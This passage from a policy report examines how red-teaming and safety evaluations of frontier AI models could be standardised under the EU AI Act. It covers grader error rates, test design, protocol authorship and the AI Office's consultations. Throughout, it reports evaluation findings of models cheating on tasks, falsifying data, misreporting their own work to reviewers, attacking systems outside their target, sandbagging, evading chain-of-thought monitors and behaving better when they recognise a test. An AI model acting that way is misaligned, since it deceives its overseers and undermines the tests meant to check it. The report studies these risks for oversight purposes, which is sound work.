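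The choice of prompts can also favour one model over another. OpenAI built its fixed jailbreak tests from prompts designed to defeat earlier models, and says that lower scores for those models are therefore expected. Astra's higher scores are still evidence that it resists these attacks better, but the size of the gap partly reflects how OpenAI chose the prompts. The company also warns that its policies, graders and test sets change over time, so scores from different system cards are generally not directly comparable. An authority comparing a developer's successive reports may therefore mistake a change in the test for a change in the model.

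A shared set of prompts would remove some of these differences. In *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks*, a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, Vanschoren (2025) cites a survey of 144 safety evaluations and notes that many cover only very specific problems. Vanschoren wants more standardisation but also considers red-teaming by human experts indispensable, because skilled adversaries may find ways round a fixed test.

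Testers using the same prompts can define success differently. For simulated conversations about mental health, OpenAI reports the share of the model's messages that comply with its policies. A conversation with one dangerous reply out of twenty scores 95% on this measure. It would score zero if one dangerous reply failed the whole conversation.

Cheating complicates the definition further. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, gave GPT-5.6 Sol a set of software tasks and detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same set-up. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. METR found that the overall result depended heavily on how it detected and treated such attempts. Counting a cheated task as solved overstates the model's skill at that task, while counting it as a failure leaves out the skill used to cheat,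 which may be more worrying.

### Errors by the grader

Automated graders miss some harmful replies and flag some harmless ones. A grader's sensitivity is the share of harmful replies it catches, and its specificity is the share of harmless replies it correctly passes. If the true success rate is α, the grader will on average report:

observed rate = sensitivity × α + (1 − specificity) × (1 − α)

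Solving for the true rate gives:

α = (observed rate − (1 − specificity)) / (sensitivity − (1 − specificity))

If a grader with 90% sensitivity and 98% specificity flags 5% of replies as harmful, the true attack success rate is (0.05 − 0.02) / (0.90 − 0.02), or about 3.4%. Nearly two in five flags are false alarms, because the grader wrongly flags 2% of harmless replies and these greatly outnumber harmful ones. If no attack had succeeded, the grader would still have flagged about 2% of replies.

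To make this correction, a team has to measure the grader's errors by having experts check samples of both the replies it flagged and the replies it passed. Larkfield's grader judged 30,400 replies from the program's attempts and the conversations by hand. It flagged 500, of which the investigator confirmed only 120 as dangerous. She also found nine dangerous replies in a sample of the 29,900 it passed. If she sampled 1,000, those nine suggest about 270 dangerous replies among all those passed, more than twice as many as the grader caught.

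A grader's error rates on one model may not apply to another. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which attacks succeed half the time on each of two models and the grader is right 80% of the time on both. The measured success rate is still 46% for the first model and 60% for the second, because the grader misses more harmful replies from the first and wrongly flags more harmless replies from the second.

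Changing the grader can reverse the ranking of two models. The same paper cites results by Andriushchenko and colleagues in which a rule-based grader put a jailbreak's success rate at 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A grader built on ChatGPT put it at 64% for Haiku and 36% for Sonnet.

Even under the "standardised protocols" in Article 55, comparisons between models could mislead. Two developers could use the same prompts, number of attempts and grader, but the grader might judge one model's replies more accurately than the other's. Chouldechova and colleagues therefore recommend checking the grader separately for each model and, where relevant, each attack method.

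A model's own statements can mislead both human and automated graders. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais et al., 2026) cites experiments in which models gave strategically dishonest answers that fooled every output-only monitor tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, LessWrong contributor peralice (2026) describes nearly being misled during a manual review. An automated grader had flagged some of Claude Fable 5.2's solutions as cheating, and the model's account of them made the flags look like software faults. A closer look showed that the model had misreported the numbers in its own code.

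### What it means to find nothing

If a red team makes 300 independent attempts and all of them fail, it can say with 95% confidence that the true success rate is no higher than about 1%. At a rate of 1%, 300 straight failures would happen only about 5% of the time, since 0.99^300 is roughly 0.05. More generally, the upper limit after n failed attempts is about 3/n. A limit of 1% is not very reassuring, because an attacker with that chance per attempt would probably succeed within 100 tries.

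A small test can easily miss rare behaviour. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, gave Astra a simulated research task and found that the model falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol had done so in 36 of 100. If Apollo had run Astra only 100 times, it would have had about an 84% chance of seeing no falsification.

The 3/n rule accounts for chance but not for a poor choice of attacks. It assumes the attempts are a random sample of what real attackers would do, which a red team cannot guarantee. Larkfield's program never obtained the live coaching in 30,000 attempts, which by this rule would put the success rate below 0.01%, but a human tester obtained it using a method the program had never tried.

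OpenAI gave Astra very difficult hacking tasks and planted a honeypot, a vulnerable system outside the assigned target that offered a forbidden shortcut. GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on the honeypot in 55.4% of cases at its highest reasoning setting, and Astra never did. OpenAI similarly cautions that this result does not establish that Astra would respect every boundary in real use, because the test covered only two planted services in unusually hard challenges.

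A red team may also find nothing because its elicitation was weak, which the Code's rules are meant to prevent, or because it had too little time. Astra's first working browser attack took 29 hours. Apollo had three days to test the model, with high-volume access and a visible chain of thought on only two of them.

### Models that recognise a test

Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw in Astra were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developers intend. This was because the testing period was short and Astra often recognised the tests. At a high reasoning setting, Astra's chain of thought mentioned being evaluated in 41.1% of samples, compared with 27.7% for the older GPT-5.5. At the maximum setting, Astra's figure was 50.6%.

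Researchers use the term "evaluation awareness" for a model's ability to detect that it is being tested. If a model behaves better when it detects a test, the result shows how it behaves in tests but may reveal little about how it behaves elsewhere.

Nolan (2025), in *‘I think you’re testing me’*, reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 often recognised when it was being tested. Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* describes GPT-5 sometimes underperforming on purpose to keep its capabilities so that it could pursue a long-term goal. The goals in the model's instructions strongly affected its deceptive behaviour, so the finding shows what GPT-5 could do under pressure but is weak evidence of how often it would do so in ordinary use.

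A model may mention in its chain of thought that it is being tested without this changing what it does. A more direct check is to tell the model it is in a test and see whether its behaviour changes. peralice did this in a test environment where Fable models tended to cheat, adding a line that said the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while the older Fable 5.1's barely changed, going from 57% to 53%. The experiment was tentative, done within days in a single environment, but the effect on Fable 5.2 was large.

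OpenAI's models also appear to be recognising tests more often. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (17 November 2026), reports that OpenAI found more signs of evaluation awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra. The newer model was also better at evading chain-of-thought monitors in some tests, while its scores on most alignment tests were similar. Mowshowitz expects future Astra models to recognise every test unless OpenAI changes course, though two releases are thin evidence for so strong a forecast. Even so, if a model recognises more tests and its score stays the same, the score becomes weaker evidence of good behaviour.

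One remedy is to make tests more like ordinary work. OpenAI took 54,218 tasks that its employees had given to coding models, kept the earlier conversation in each, and had Astra produce the next turn with simulated tools. Astra's reasoning showed evaluation awareness in 9.6% of these cases, well below the rates in Apollo's tests but above GPT-5.6 Sol's 2.8%. Astra also received 53% fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than GPT-5.6 Sol. The reduction was about 57% after OpenAI excluded tasks in which either model had mentioned a test, so openly stated awareness of being tested does not explain the improvement.

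A model might also recognise a test without saying so, which is much harder to measure. OpenAI uses the term "metagaming" for a model's reasoning about feedback or oversight outside the scenario it has been given, and warns that such reasoning may not remain readable in the chain of thought. Measured rates of test recognition may therefore be too low, and a fall could mean either that the model recognises fewer tests or that it mentions them less often.

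The rates are hard to compare. The trade publication Forkast reports Apollo's figure as 43% for a version of GPT-5.5, well above the 27.7% in OpenAI's Astra card. The two figures may come from different versions, settings or sets of tests.

A model that recognizes a test can also look worse than it is. The UK AI Security Institute put Astra in simulated hacking challenges where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked targets outside the challenge in 60 of 499 samples. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500. It often considered that the environment might be simulated, and sometimes correctly spotted flaws in the simulation. If it attacked only because it had concluded that the environment was simulated, the result is weaker evidence of what it would do on the real internet. The institute has begun further experiments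 to find out.

### What must accompany the number

Vishwarupe and colleagues list what a reader needs in order to assess a claim such as "our model refuses 94% of harmful prompts". Their list has the prompts, the grading procedure, the exact model version and the scoring rules. For a claim that a model falls below a danger threshold, they add the threshold and the reasons for it. The problems with attempts, graders and test recognition call for a longer list. Before an authority can interpret an attack success rate, it needs at least:

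- the model version, its settings and the safeguards that were active;
- the prompts or tasks, and how the team chose them, including whether it designed them to defeat an earlier model;
- the attackers' skills, tools, access and time, and their reason for stopping;
- the number of goals, the number of attempts at each, and whether the rate counts goals or attempts;
- the definition of success, including how the team treated refusals, partial answers and cheating;
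- the grader's sensitivity and specificity on this model's replies, with the size of the samples used to measure them;
- the margin of error, or the upper limit if no attack succeeded;
- how often the model showed signs of recognising the test, and how the team looked for them.

The authority also needs access to the results of individual attempts if it wants to recalculate the rate under different rules. Chouldechova and colleagues had to run new experiments for their paper because the logs from earlier work were not detailed enough.

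Some of this material, such as working prompts for a biological weapons test, is too dangerous to publish. Vishwarupe and colleagues propose that qualified reviewers examine it in confidence. If that is impossible, they would let a developer describe the result but not use it to argue that the model is safe enough to release. Their proposal covers papers at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, but an authority could apply the same rule to a developer's report.

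## Who could write the protocol

A protocol could settle most items on that list before testing starts, but Article 55 of the AI Act does not specify who should write it. During the 2023 negotiations, companies, researchers and governments made concrete proposals on this point, but legislators adopted none of them in full.

### What the 2023 drafts proposed

The European Parliament's text of June 2023 required developers to involve independent experts in testing foundation models, according to *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act*, an analysis of the final deal. Microsoft (2023) asked the negotiators to reconsider making those experts compulsory, although it had already committed to arrange independent auditors' access to some of its most capable models. It also wanted the duty to cover "identified risks" instead of "reasonably foreseeable" ones, arguing that a model's maker cannot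 foresee every use. That change could have rewarded developers for looking less hard, since the duty would not have covered risks they had not identified.

Google's *Considerations regarding a tiered approach for foundation models and general purpose AI* (2023) accepted internal red-teaming as one way to assess risk but opposed "prescribing the precise method". Google pointed out that the industry had no settled standards on how much access testers should get, which weaknesses they should look for or how they should disclose them. It proposed that developers disclose their red-teaming methods and procedures to the authority instead of the results, which it considered sensitive for security and commercial reasons.

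Some smaller European companies wanted the authority to develop the protocol. The European AI Forum's *Regulation of Foundation Models / General Purpose AI* (2023), a joint statement with the companies Aleph Alpha, Lengoo and Nyonic, objected that a plan from Spain, which then chaired the Council, left the red-teaming requirements unclear. The statement proposed internal red-teaming for all foundation models, using "an approach to be developed by the competent authority (AI Office) with stakeholders". Closed models would also be tested by outside testers vetted by the AI Office, which would receive the results. Developers that published their models and risk documentation would be exempt from the outside testing, which would favour open business models over closed ones.

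Civil society groups and academics focused on access and reporting. In *An EU AI Act that works for people and society* (2023), the Ada Lovelace Institute asked developers to let vetted researchers inspect their models, including by red-teaming. Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models (Stanford CRFM, 2023) proposed a compromise in which developers of high-impact models would red-team their own models and report the results to the AI Office. The Office would choose the risk categories, decide which evaluations were acceptable for each and supply reporting templates. Stanford's proposal gave the authority a more specific role in writing the protocol than the others did.

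Several proposals reserved the heaviest duties for a few companies. *Heavy is the Head that Wears the Crown* (2023), a blueprint from the policy non-profit The Future Society, divided the field into three tiers. It applied all its requirements only to cutting-edge models, which then came from about ten providers. A much shorter list applied to more than 400 providers of generative AI systems. A detailed protocol is more practical for ten companies than for 400 because whoever writes it can discuss it with each company.

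On 7 November, Spain proposed adversarial evaluation of high-impact models by "internal or qualified external red teams", as the law firm Akin reported in *Further Progress on Clarifying Obligations on AI Foundation Models* (2023). Three days later the talks stalled because France, Germany and Italy refused tighter rules for foundation models, according to Bareis (2023). The compromise text of 28 November, the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), applied the phrase "standardised protocols and tools" to every general-purpose model but mentioned adversarial testing only in an annex, as something for developers to describe "where applicable".

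The final Act narrowed the evaluation duty to models with systemic risk and moved adversarial testing into the article itself. It kept the codes of practice and the scientific panel, which helps develop evaluation methods, but dropped Parliament's compulsory independent experts and Spain's vetted testers. No article requires the AI Office to write a red-teaming protocol, although the Office must encourage and facilitate codes of practice, and stakeholders may help draw them up. Under Article 41, the Commission can adopt "common specifications" itself if it requests a European standard and the standards bodies refuse or fail to deliver an adequate one.

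### Five possible authors

The choice of author affects who decides what the team must find out, how it attacks and when it may stop.

| Author | Who sets the questions | Who chooses the attacks | Who decides that the effort was enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer, under general principles | The developer, within broad categories of risk | The developer | The developer |
| Industry body | Member companies together | Each company | Each company, unless members agree on a minimum |
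| Standards body | A committee of experts, many from companies | The committee if the test is fixed, otherwise the tester | The committee, if the standard includes a minimum |
| Independent evaluator | The evaluator | The evaluator | The evaluator, within the time and access it gets |
| Authority | The authority | The authority or its contractor | The authority |

The EU currently relies mainly on the developer to write the protocol. The Code of Practice lists four risks that every signatory must assess and sets out principles for good testing, but the company writes the scenarios and designs the attacks. Developers can bring in outsiders without giving up this role. *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming* (Siva Kumar, 2026) describes Microsoft's External Red Team Alliance, which works with universities, researchers and regional experts. These partners may think of attacks that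 Microsoft's staff would miss, but the programme still belongs to Microsoft.

The Frontier Model Forum is the obvious industry body to write the protocol, because its founding members are Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. *No Safety Without Standards* (Lee, 2024) reported that these companies agreed on the need for secure, well-defined settings for red-teaming. The Forum has since published guidance on evaluations, but following it is voluntary. OWASP, a broader, open community of software security specialists, has produced something closer to a working protocol. Its *GenAI Red Teaming Manual Version 1.0* (2026) divides an exercise into eight phases, from planning and reconnaissance to reporting and repair. Two companies could follow all eight phases and still get results that nobody can compare, if they chose different harms and put in different amounts of effort.

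A standard from CEN and CENELEC, two of the EU's recognised standards bodies, could carry more legal weight than either document, because companies that follow a harmonised standard are presumed to comply with the Act. However, the Commission's 2023 request to the two bodies concerned high-risk AI systems, a separate category in the Act, and the bodies missed the original deadline of April 2025. Internationally, the joint AI committee of ISO and IEC has opened a project on red-teaming within its 42119 series on testing AI. An international standard would suit an industry whose largest companies are American. RAND's *General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence (GPAI) Models and GPAI Models with Systemic Risk* notes that these companies must meet the EU's testing duties to sell there, whatever the United States decides.

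Standards bodies often agree on vocabulary before they agree on tests. On 9 November 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2026) released a draft classification of attacks on AI systems, including agents, and of ways to limit those attacks. NIST intends the draft to inform later standards and is taking comments until 18 December. Shared definitions would help two companies describe the same attack in the same words, but would not specify how much effort each should put into attempting it.

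Independent evaluators already write protocols for their own tests. METR, for example, chose the software tasks it gave GPT-5.6 Sol and decided how to count cheating. But an evaluator may not have enough time with a model to carry out a sound protocol. Apollo Research had only three days with GPT-6 Astra. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, recommends in its *Response to the NIST RFI on Auditing, Evaluating, and Red-Teaming AI Systems* that outside testers have sufficient access, expertise and resources as well as independence.

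An authority can both write and run the test. In November 2026, the US Government Accountability Office, which audits the federal government for Congress, reported that it had covertly used common AI platforms to create viable attack plans. Covert testing stops a developer from preparing for the test, but it works only on products already available to the public. China has put test requirements into a national standard, while the EU's AI Office is still gathering methods from outside experts.

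### How the EU arranges attacks on banks

Financial regulators have already had to decide how to standardise attacks by skilled people on very different organisations. In 2018 the European Central Bank published TIBER-EU, a framework for testing financial firms with realistic cyberattacks, which drew on earlier British and Dutch schemes. Since January 2025, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has required banks and other financial firms selected by the authorities to hold such tests, normally at least every three years.

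Suppose the authority selects a bank. A small control team inside the bank proposes which critical functions to test, such as payments, and the authority approves the scope. Threat intelligence specialists then study which criminals or hostile states might attack the bank and how. The control team uses their work to select at least three scenarios, and the red team turns these into an attack plan, which the authority must also approve.

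The red team then attacks the bank's live systems for at least twelve weeks. The bank's defenders do not know about the test, so it shows whether they would notice a real intruder. Afterwards the attackers and defenders go through the attack together, and the bank writes a repair plan. The authority receives a summary of the findings, the plan and evidence that the test followed the rules. If the test met the requirements, the authority issues an attestation, which authorities in other EU countries recognise.

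DORA allows internal testers within limits. The largest banks, which the European Central Bank supervises directly, must hire external red teams. Other firms may use their own staff if the authority approves and finds no conflict of interest, but they must bring in external testers for every third test. When a firm uses its own testers, the threat intelligence must still come from outside, so that the people who work out how an attacker might behave are not employees of the firm being tested.

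Under this system, the authority can hold every bank to the same stages, approvals and minimum attack period, while each red team adapts its hacking techniques to the bank. AI developers could work under similar rules, with the authority approving scenarios and someone other than the developer supplying the threat intelligence.

The comparison with banks is weaker when it comes to deciding what to test. A bank can list its critical functions, but a developer may not know which dangerous abilities its model has. Investigators have also studied many real bank break-ins, whereas Google DeepMind found little historical data for its estimates of harm. Threat intelligence about biological attacks with AI would therefore rest much more on expert judgement.

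Timing is another difference. Under DORA, banks undergo tests while already operating. Each test takes months, and tests are usually years apart. An AI developer may release several models in a year, and the most useful test comes before release, when the AI Act gives the authority less power. Twelve weeks of attacks on every new version could delay each release by about three months. A shorter test for small updates would help, but someone would have to decide which updates are small, and even small changes to a model can alter its behaviour.

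A bank test also has a clearer end point. The red team succeeds if it reaches the payment system, and the defenders show some skill if they stop it. An AI red team that gets dangerous instructions from a model still has to work out whether those instructions would help anyone. The bank procedure is therefore a better guide to scoping, supervising and recording an AI test than to interpreting the result.

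### Expertise against capture

The best argument for letting developers write the protocol is that they know how to attack their own models. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) acknowledges that most people able to run expert red-teaming at scale work for AI companies. Some of the tools are also private. OpenAI built GPT-Red, an automated attacker, to harden GPT-5.6 against prompt injection. According to *OpenAI built GPT-Red to hack its own AI, and hid it* (Constantin, 2026), the company kept GPT-Red in-house because it worked too well to release. An outside committee could not have put GPT-Red's attacks into a standard, because it would not have known about them.

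However, part of this advantage comes from access, which developers control. Knowing how to attack models is also different from understanding the harm. At Larkfield, the invented developer, the former fraud investigator knew more than the engineers about what a gang would need. Kennedy and colleagues cite critics who say in-house teams lack diversity and favour the developer's categories of harm over those users would choose.

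Capture is the risk that regulated companies will shape the rules in their own favor. This can happen without bad faith. A committee of engineers from five developers might prefer tests that their existing software can run, and leave out an expensive scenario because none of them has tried it. Stanford CRFM warned that "a small cadre of industry actors" could largely drive the work of standards bodies. The warning concerned the threshold for the strictest rules, but companies have at least as much at stake in how hard the tests are.

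Giving the job to a public authority reduces this risk but doesn't remove it, because the AI Office's small evaluation staff would need advice from the companies the office supervises. Independent evaluators may also hesitate to write a demanding protocol if they depend on developers for access or income. It therefore matters who has the final say on which dangers to test and the minimum amount of testing. Developers can supply most of the technical knowledge without having that authority.

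### Comparable results against ageing tests

An authority responsible for several developers wants results it can compare. Lee noted in 2024 that people often described red-teaming as "more art than science", and that it lacked the standard practices needed for meaningful comparisons. Exercises still vary greatly. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026) lists some exercises with fewer than 100 red-teamers and others with 1,000 or more.

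A fixed test would remove much of this variation. In its 2023 paper, Google compared performance tests for AI models to crash tests for cars. A crash test stays useful for years because a concrete wall doesn't change in response to a car's design, but people who attack AI models look for weak points and change their methods when a developer blocks the old ones. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of NIST, has encountered this problem. Describing a red-teaming competition with Gray Swan, NIST notes that models are becoming "increasingly robust to known static attacks", which makes benchmarking harder. A model may therefore score better every year on a fixed test while remaining open to new attacks.

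Developers can also train their models for the test, deliberately or not. Keeping the prompts secret offers limited protection, because they normally pass through the developer's own computers the first time anyone uses them. An authority would need either strict limits on what the developer may store or a steady supply of new prompts.

Open-ended search copes better with changing attacks, and it can also supply material for later fixed tests. In the Gray Swan competition, participants devised their own attacks, and the organisers agreed to share the data, including attack strategies, with the government centre. The centre plans to use it to improve future competitions and its own security measurements. A competition in Singapore produced data for new benchmarks, according to Kennedy and colleagues.

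Open-ended searches, however, are hard to compare. If one team finds six weaknesses in its model and another team finds two in a different model, the first model may be worse or the first team may be better. A sensible protocol would therefore include a small fixed test to catch old weaknesses that return, and reserve most of the testing for open-ended search. NIST (2026) presents a mathematical proof, based on the logic of Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems, to support continuously monitoring and updating AI systems. If security needs continual updating, the protocol will too, and whoever writes it needs the power to revise it quickly. A formal standards committee usually takes years to agree on a text, so it is poorly suited to maintaining a list of attacks.

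### A government framework in use

In October 2024 Humane Intelligence, a non-profit that organises public evaluations, ran a red-teaming exercise at CAMLIS, a security conference in Arlington, Virginia. According to Kennedy and colleagues, who include several of the organisers, the aim was for participants to look for weaknesses in several AI products and to judge whether NIST AI 600-1, a US government guide to the risks of generative AI, was useful for red-teaming.

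The organisers had already held an online qualifying round with NIST, open to any adult living in the United States, and 457 people enrolled. NIST's programme supplied three scenarios, and the participants chose their own attacks. They tried to make a meal planner give harmful advice about food, a travel assistant invent facts or produce nonsensical plans, and a film and television guide reveal spoilers. The organisers chose the conference red team from the 30 highest scorers.

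At the conference, two teams attacked office software that used generative AI. The models or applications came from four owners that had applied to take part. The teams tried to produce failures in six risk categories, then assessed how well the categories worked as instructions for an attack. The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps* reports that around 40 participants found 139 new ways to break the systems. That is a lot for two days' work, but the count doesn't show how often attacks succeeded, how serious the failures were, or how the four owners' products compared.

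The government never published the participants' report. One participant confirmed this in a blog post, *unofficial publication* (2025), which says the report was due in January 2025, the month the US administration changed, and that WIRED covered the story that August. According to The Decoder, the reasons were reportedly political. People writing other protocols therefore did not get to see a rare assessment of a public framework by people who had just used it. Kennedy and colleagues explain that this assessment was worth having because critics had argued that popular lists of AI risks were too general to use directly in most exercises.

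Asked to test for "harmful information", one tester might ask about medicine and another about explosives. Larkfield's investigator had a much more usable instruction, to find out whether the chatbot would coach a scammer through a customer's questions. Someone has to turn a broad category into that kind of task, and whoever does so has considerable control over what the test can find.

The episode also shows that a protocol left entirely to a government authority, though protected from commercial pressure, is exposed to political pressure. A requirement, agreed before anyone knows the results, to publish the method and a summary of each trial would make a framework harder to suppress.

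### Dividing the protocol

The authority and the developer could divide the protocol to use the strengths of both. The authority would set the questions, the minimum effort and what must be recorded, and the developer would choose the attacks. The NIST qualifying round used part of this arrangement, setting the scenarios but leaving the choice of attacks open. DORA is similar, but also gives the authority a say in the attack plan.

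For Larkfield, the authority might ask whether four people with no programming skills could use the chatbot to take money from bank customers. The authority might require ten days of attacks on both the helpful-only version and the finished product, by a team that includes a fraud specialist. Larkfield would have to log every attempt, measure its grader's errors and explain why it stopped testing. Larkfield would still be free to split a request across several conversations, the method that worked in its own exercise.

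If a competitor had to test the same question with the same minimum effort, the authority could compare how long each team took to get usable help. The comparison would be rough, because one team might be more skilled. But the difference between "eight days by a qualified team" and "twenty minutes by a novice" would be large enough to matter, even if they used different attacks.

The division also lets an authority publish the question and the required effort without revealing dangerous details, such as a working attack. The authority doesn't have to revise the protocol each time someone finds a new jailbreak, and a developer cannot avoid testing for an inconvenient danger by leaving it out of its scenarios.

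The minimum effort is the hardest part of the protocol to get right. A company can fill ten days with feeble attempts, and 200,000 GPU-hours of automated attacks may all miss the same weakness. The authority could check a team's skill by giving it an older model with a weakness that the authority already knows about. If the team didn't find it, its failure to break the new model would be weak evidence that the model is secure until the team improved. This would test only one kind of skill, but it would be more informative than the team's academic degrees.

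A developer under pressure to release may also treat a minimum as a maximum. If the rules require ten days, it may stop on the tenth, even if the team has a promising lead. The protocol could require the team to pursue unresolved leads and reserve part of its time for dangers outside the authority's questions. Larkfield needed that freedom to discover that its chatbot would vouch for a fraudulent caller.

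This split would probably work best for hacking, where an authority can describe a target and check whether the model broke into it. It would be harder to apply to loss of control, because experts would first have to agree on what test behaviour counts as evidence of that risk. For such risks, the authority might set a broad question and require the developer to justify its choice of scenario.

The Code of Practice contains parts of this arrangement, but its 20 business days are an example, not a binding minimum. The developer also still decides what each risk means in practice. The largest change would be having the authority write or approve the scenarios, which would require people with current knowledge of each danger.

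Martino Lena proposes a less demanding change, because fixed safety standards may be the wrong goal for such fast-moving technology. The AI Office would maintain a public taxonomy of the points at which developers make value judgements, from identifying risks to monitoring a model after release. Developers would record what they decided at each point and why, but the taxonomy would not prescribe their decisions. Martino Lena wants the next revision of the Code to include the taxonomy.

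One of Martino Lena's examples is OpenAI's decision to count Astra's refusals as correct answers in a capability test. The system card does not separate this judgement from the technical details. OpenAI also released Astra after finding that its reasoning had become harder to monitor, and relied on the model's alignment as the main safeguard. Better measurements could inform that decision but not settle how much loss of monitoring is acceptable.

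If the AI Office used the same list for every developer, it could see which choices most companies share and ask the others to explain theirs. For example, if four developers count refusals as possible successes and a fifth counts them as failures, the Office could see that the fifth company's lower danger score might be due to its scoring rule rather than its model. The Office could begin without waiting for the companies, since the examples in the proposal all come from public documents.

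Disclosure alone would not improve a poor test. A developer could state that it stopped testing after two days because of its release date and still comply fully with the taxonomy. The list might also miss a choice that nobody had recognised as one, such as the software setting that limited Larkfield's automated attacks to single conversations.

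## How the AI Office develops testing methods with stakeholders

The AI Office has so far developed its view of good testing mostly by consulting others through several bodies and events. Few of the participants have any decision-making power.

| Channel | Who takes part | What they can decide | Main results by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting of the Code | 13 independent experts, with comments from about 1,000 participants | The experts settled the wording; the Commission and member states judged the whole text | The Code of July 2025 |
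| Evaluator workshops and network | Organisations and individuals who test models or study testing | Nothing formal | Criteria for judging tests; workshop reports |
| Signatory Taskforce | Companies that signed the Code and chose to join, with the AI Office in the chair | Nothing binding | Shared readings of parts of the Code |
| Joint Research Centre | The Commission's own scientists | Nothing formal; they advise | Studies of testing methods |
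| Scientific panel | Independent experts | Whether to warn the Commission of a systemic risk | Questions for the AI Office to put to developers |
| Advisory Forum | Commercial and non-commercial organisations | Its own advice | Rules of procedure and first discussions |

### Drafting the Code

The experts who wrote the Code started work in September 2024 as chairs and vice-chairs of four working groups. According to the AI Office's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the AI Office chose them for their expertise, experience and independence, including having no financial interests at stake. Participants commented on successive drafts, but the chairs decided what to change.

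The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, then had to decide whether the finished Code was adequate. The Commission says it could not edit the text. That became an issue when a Member of the European Parliament complained that the Code seemed to sometimes exempt providers from the Act's duty to record energy use. The Commission replied that it could only judge the Code as a whole. Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho closed her inquiry on 8 October 2026 and urged the Commission to meet the Act's objectives on energy data (European Ombudsman, *Ombudswoman encourages Commission to fulfil AI Act objectives for energy consumption data*, 2026).

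The same limit applies to the rules on red-teaming. If a sentence in Appendix 3 turns out to be too weak, the Commission cannot simply replace it. It must either issue guidance on how to read the sentence or wait for a revision of the Code.

### Workshops for evaluators

The AI Office held its first workshop for evaluators online on 13 December 2024, while the chairs were still drafting the code of practice. More than 70 organisations took part. According to a copy of the invitation posted on the forum LessWrong, *Call for evaluators*, organisations had to be based in Europe or have a European leader, which would have ruled out some experienced American testers.

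For the second workshop, in Brussels on 28 April 2025, organisations submitted tests they had already built. Independent reviewers scored recent tests against draft criteria for proportionate risk assessment, and participants then discussed whether the criteria worked. The European Commission promised a summary of where existing tests met the criteria and where they fell short in the Danish version of its announcement, *EU's AI-kontor afholder workshop med fysisk fremmøde*.

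The Network of Evaluators came out of these two events. Its members are the organisations and individuals who agreed to join when they attended either workshop, according to the European Commission's *Call for participants* (June 2026). The network is therefore closer to a list of specialists the AI Office can consult than to a committee with seats and votes.

Later workshops have dealt with narrower topics. One in July 2026 covered the qualifications and independence of external evaluators. The next, in January 2027, will cover "embedded" evaluation, in which independent testers work inside a developer for an extended period with access much like an employee's. According to the European Commission's *Call for participants* of 27 November, experts send in proposals, which the AI Office uses to select participants. The AI Office then combines the proposals into one document, which the selected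 participants comment on before they meet.

Under this procedure, an outsider can influence the result early with a good written proposal, but the AI Office sets the questions, picks the participants and writes the combined document. After the July workshop, the AI Office published written answers to participants' concerns. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* describes these answers as current views that may change.

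The AI Office also has some testing experience of its own. It was one of three members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes that ran cybersecurity tests of AI agents for a joint exercise, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025).

### The Signatory Taskforce

Companies that had signed the Code still had to work out what its general wording required of them. They discuss this with the AI Office in the Signatory Taskforce, founded on 30 January 2026. BABL AI's *EU AI Office Establishes Signatory Taskforce* reports that membership is optional and that most signatories have joined.

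The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that have signed the whole Code, including Google, OpenAI and small European firms such as Pleias. xAI has signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta is not on the list. Many of the signatories do not make models with systemic risk, so the discussions of red-teaming directly affect only some of them.

The taskforce discussed safety on 27 March and 17 July 2026. CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* reports that the July meeting covered "marginal-risk" clauses, among other topics. A developer may include such a clause in its Framework, the document that sets out how it manages systemic risks, to allow itself to go ahead with a more capable model if a competitor has already released a potentially unsafe one. The AI Office told the signatories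 to use these clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate safeguards.

That advice affects what happens after a bad red-team result. Without it, a developer whose model failed a test might argue that a rival's model was just as dangerous and release its own anyway. Companies do not have to follow the advice, but one that ignores it can no longer claim not to know its supervisor's view.

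### Turning "harmful manipulation" into a test

The taskforce has also discussed harmful manipulation, one of the four risks that signatories with systemic-risk models must always assess. The Code defines it broadly as strategically distorting the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or high-stakes decision-makers through persuasion, deception or personal targeting. A red team cannot test for all of that at once. Transluce, a non-profit laboratory that studies AI models, presented scenarios to the taskforce to make the risk more concrete.

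A scenario has to specify who is manipulating whom, how, and for what purpose. In an invented example, a town is about to vote on closing its swimming pool. Someone who wants it closed has a week, a list of residents and a chatbot, and plans to send each resident a different message. The subject is harmless enough for an experiment, but the same method could work in a national election.

The team now has to choose what to measure. It could ask the model for 500 tailored messages and count how many it writes. This is cheap and tests the safeguards, but a model that writes all 500 may not persuade anybody. Alternatively, the team could run an uplift study. Volunteers would talk to the chatbot for ten minutes and state their opinion of the pool before and after, while a second group would read a leaflet written by a person. The study would cost far more, and the team would have to tell the volunteers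 afterwards what the experiment was for.

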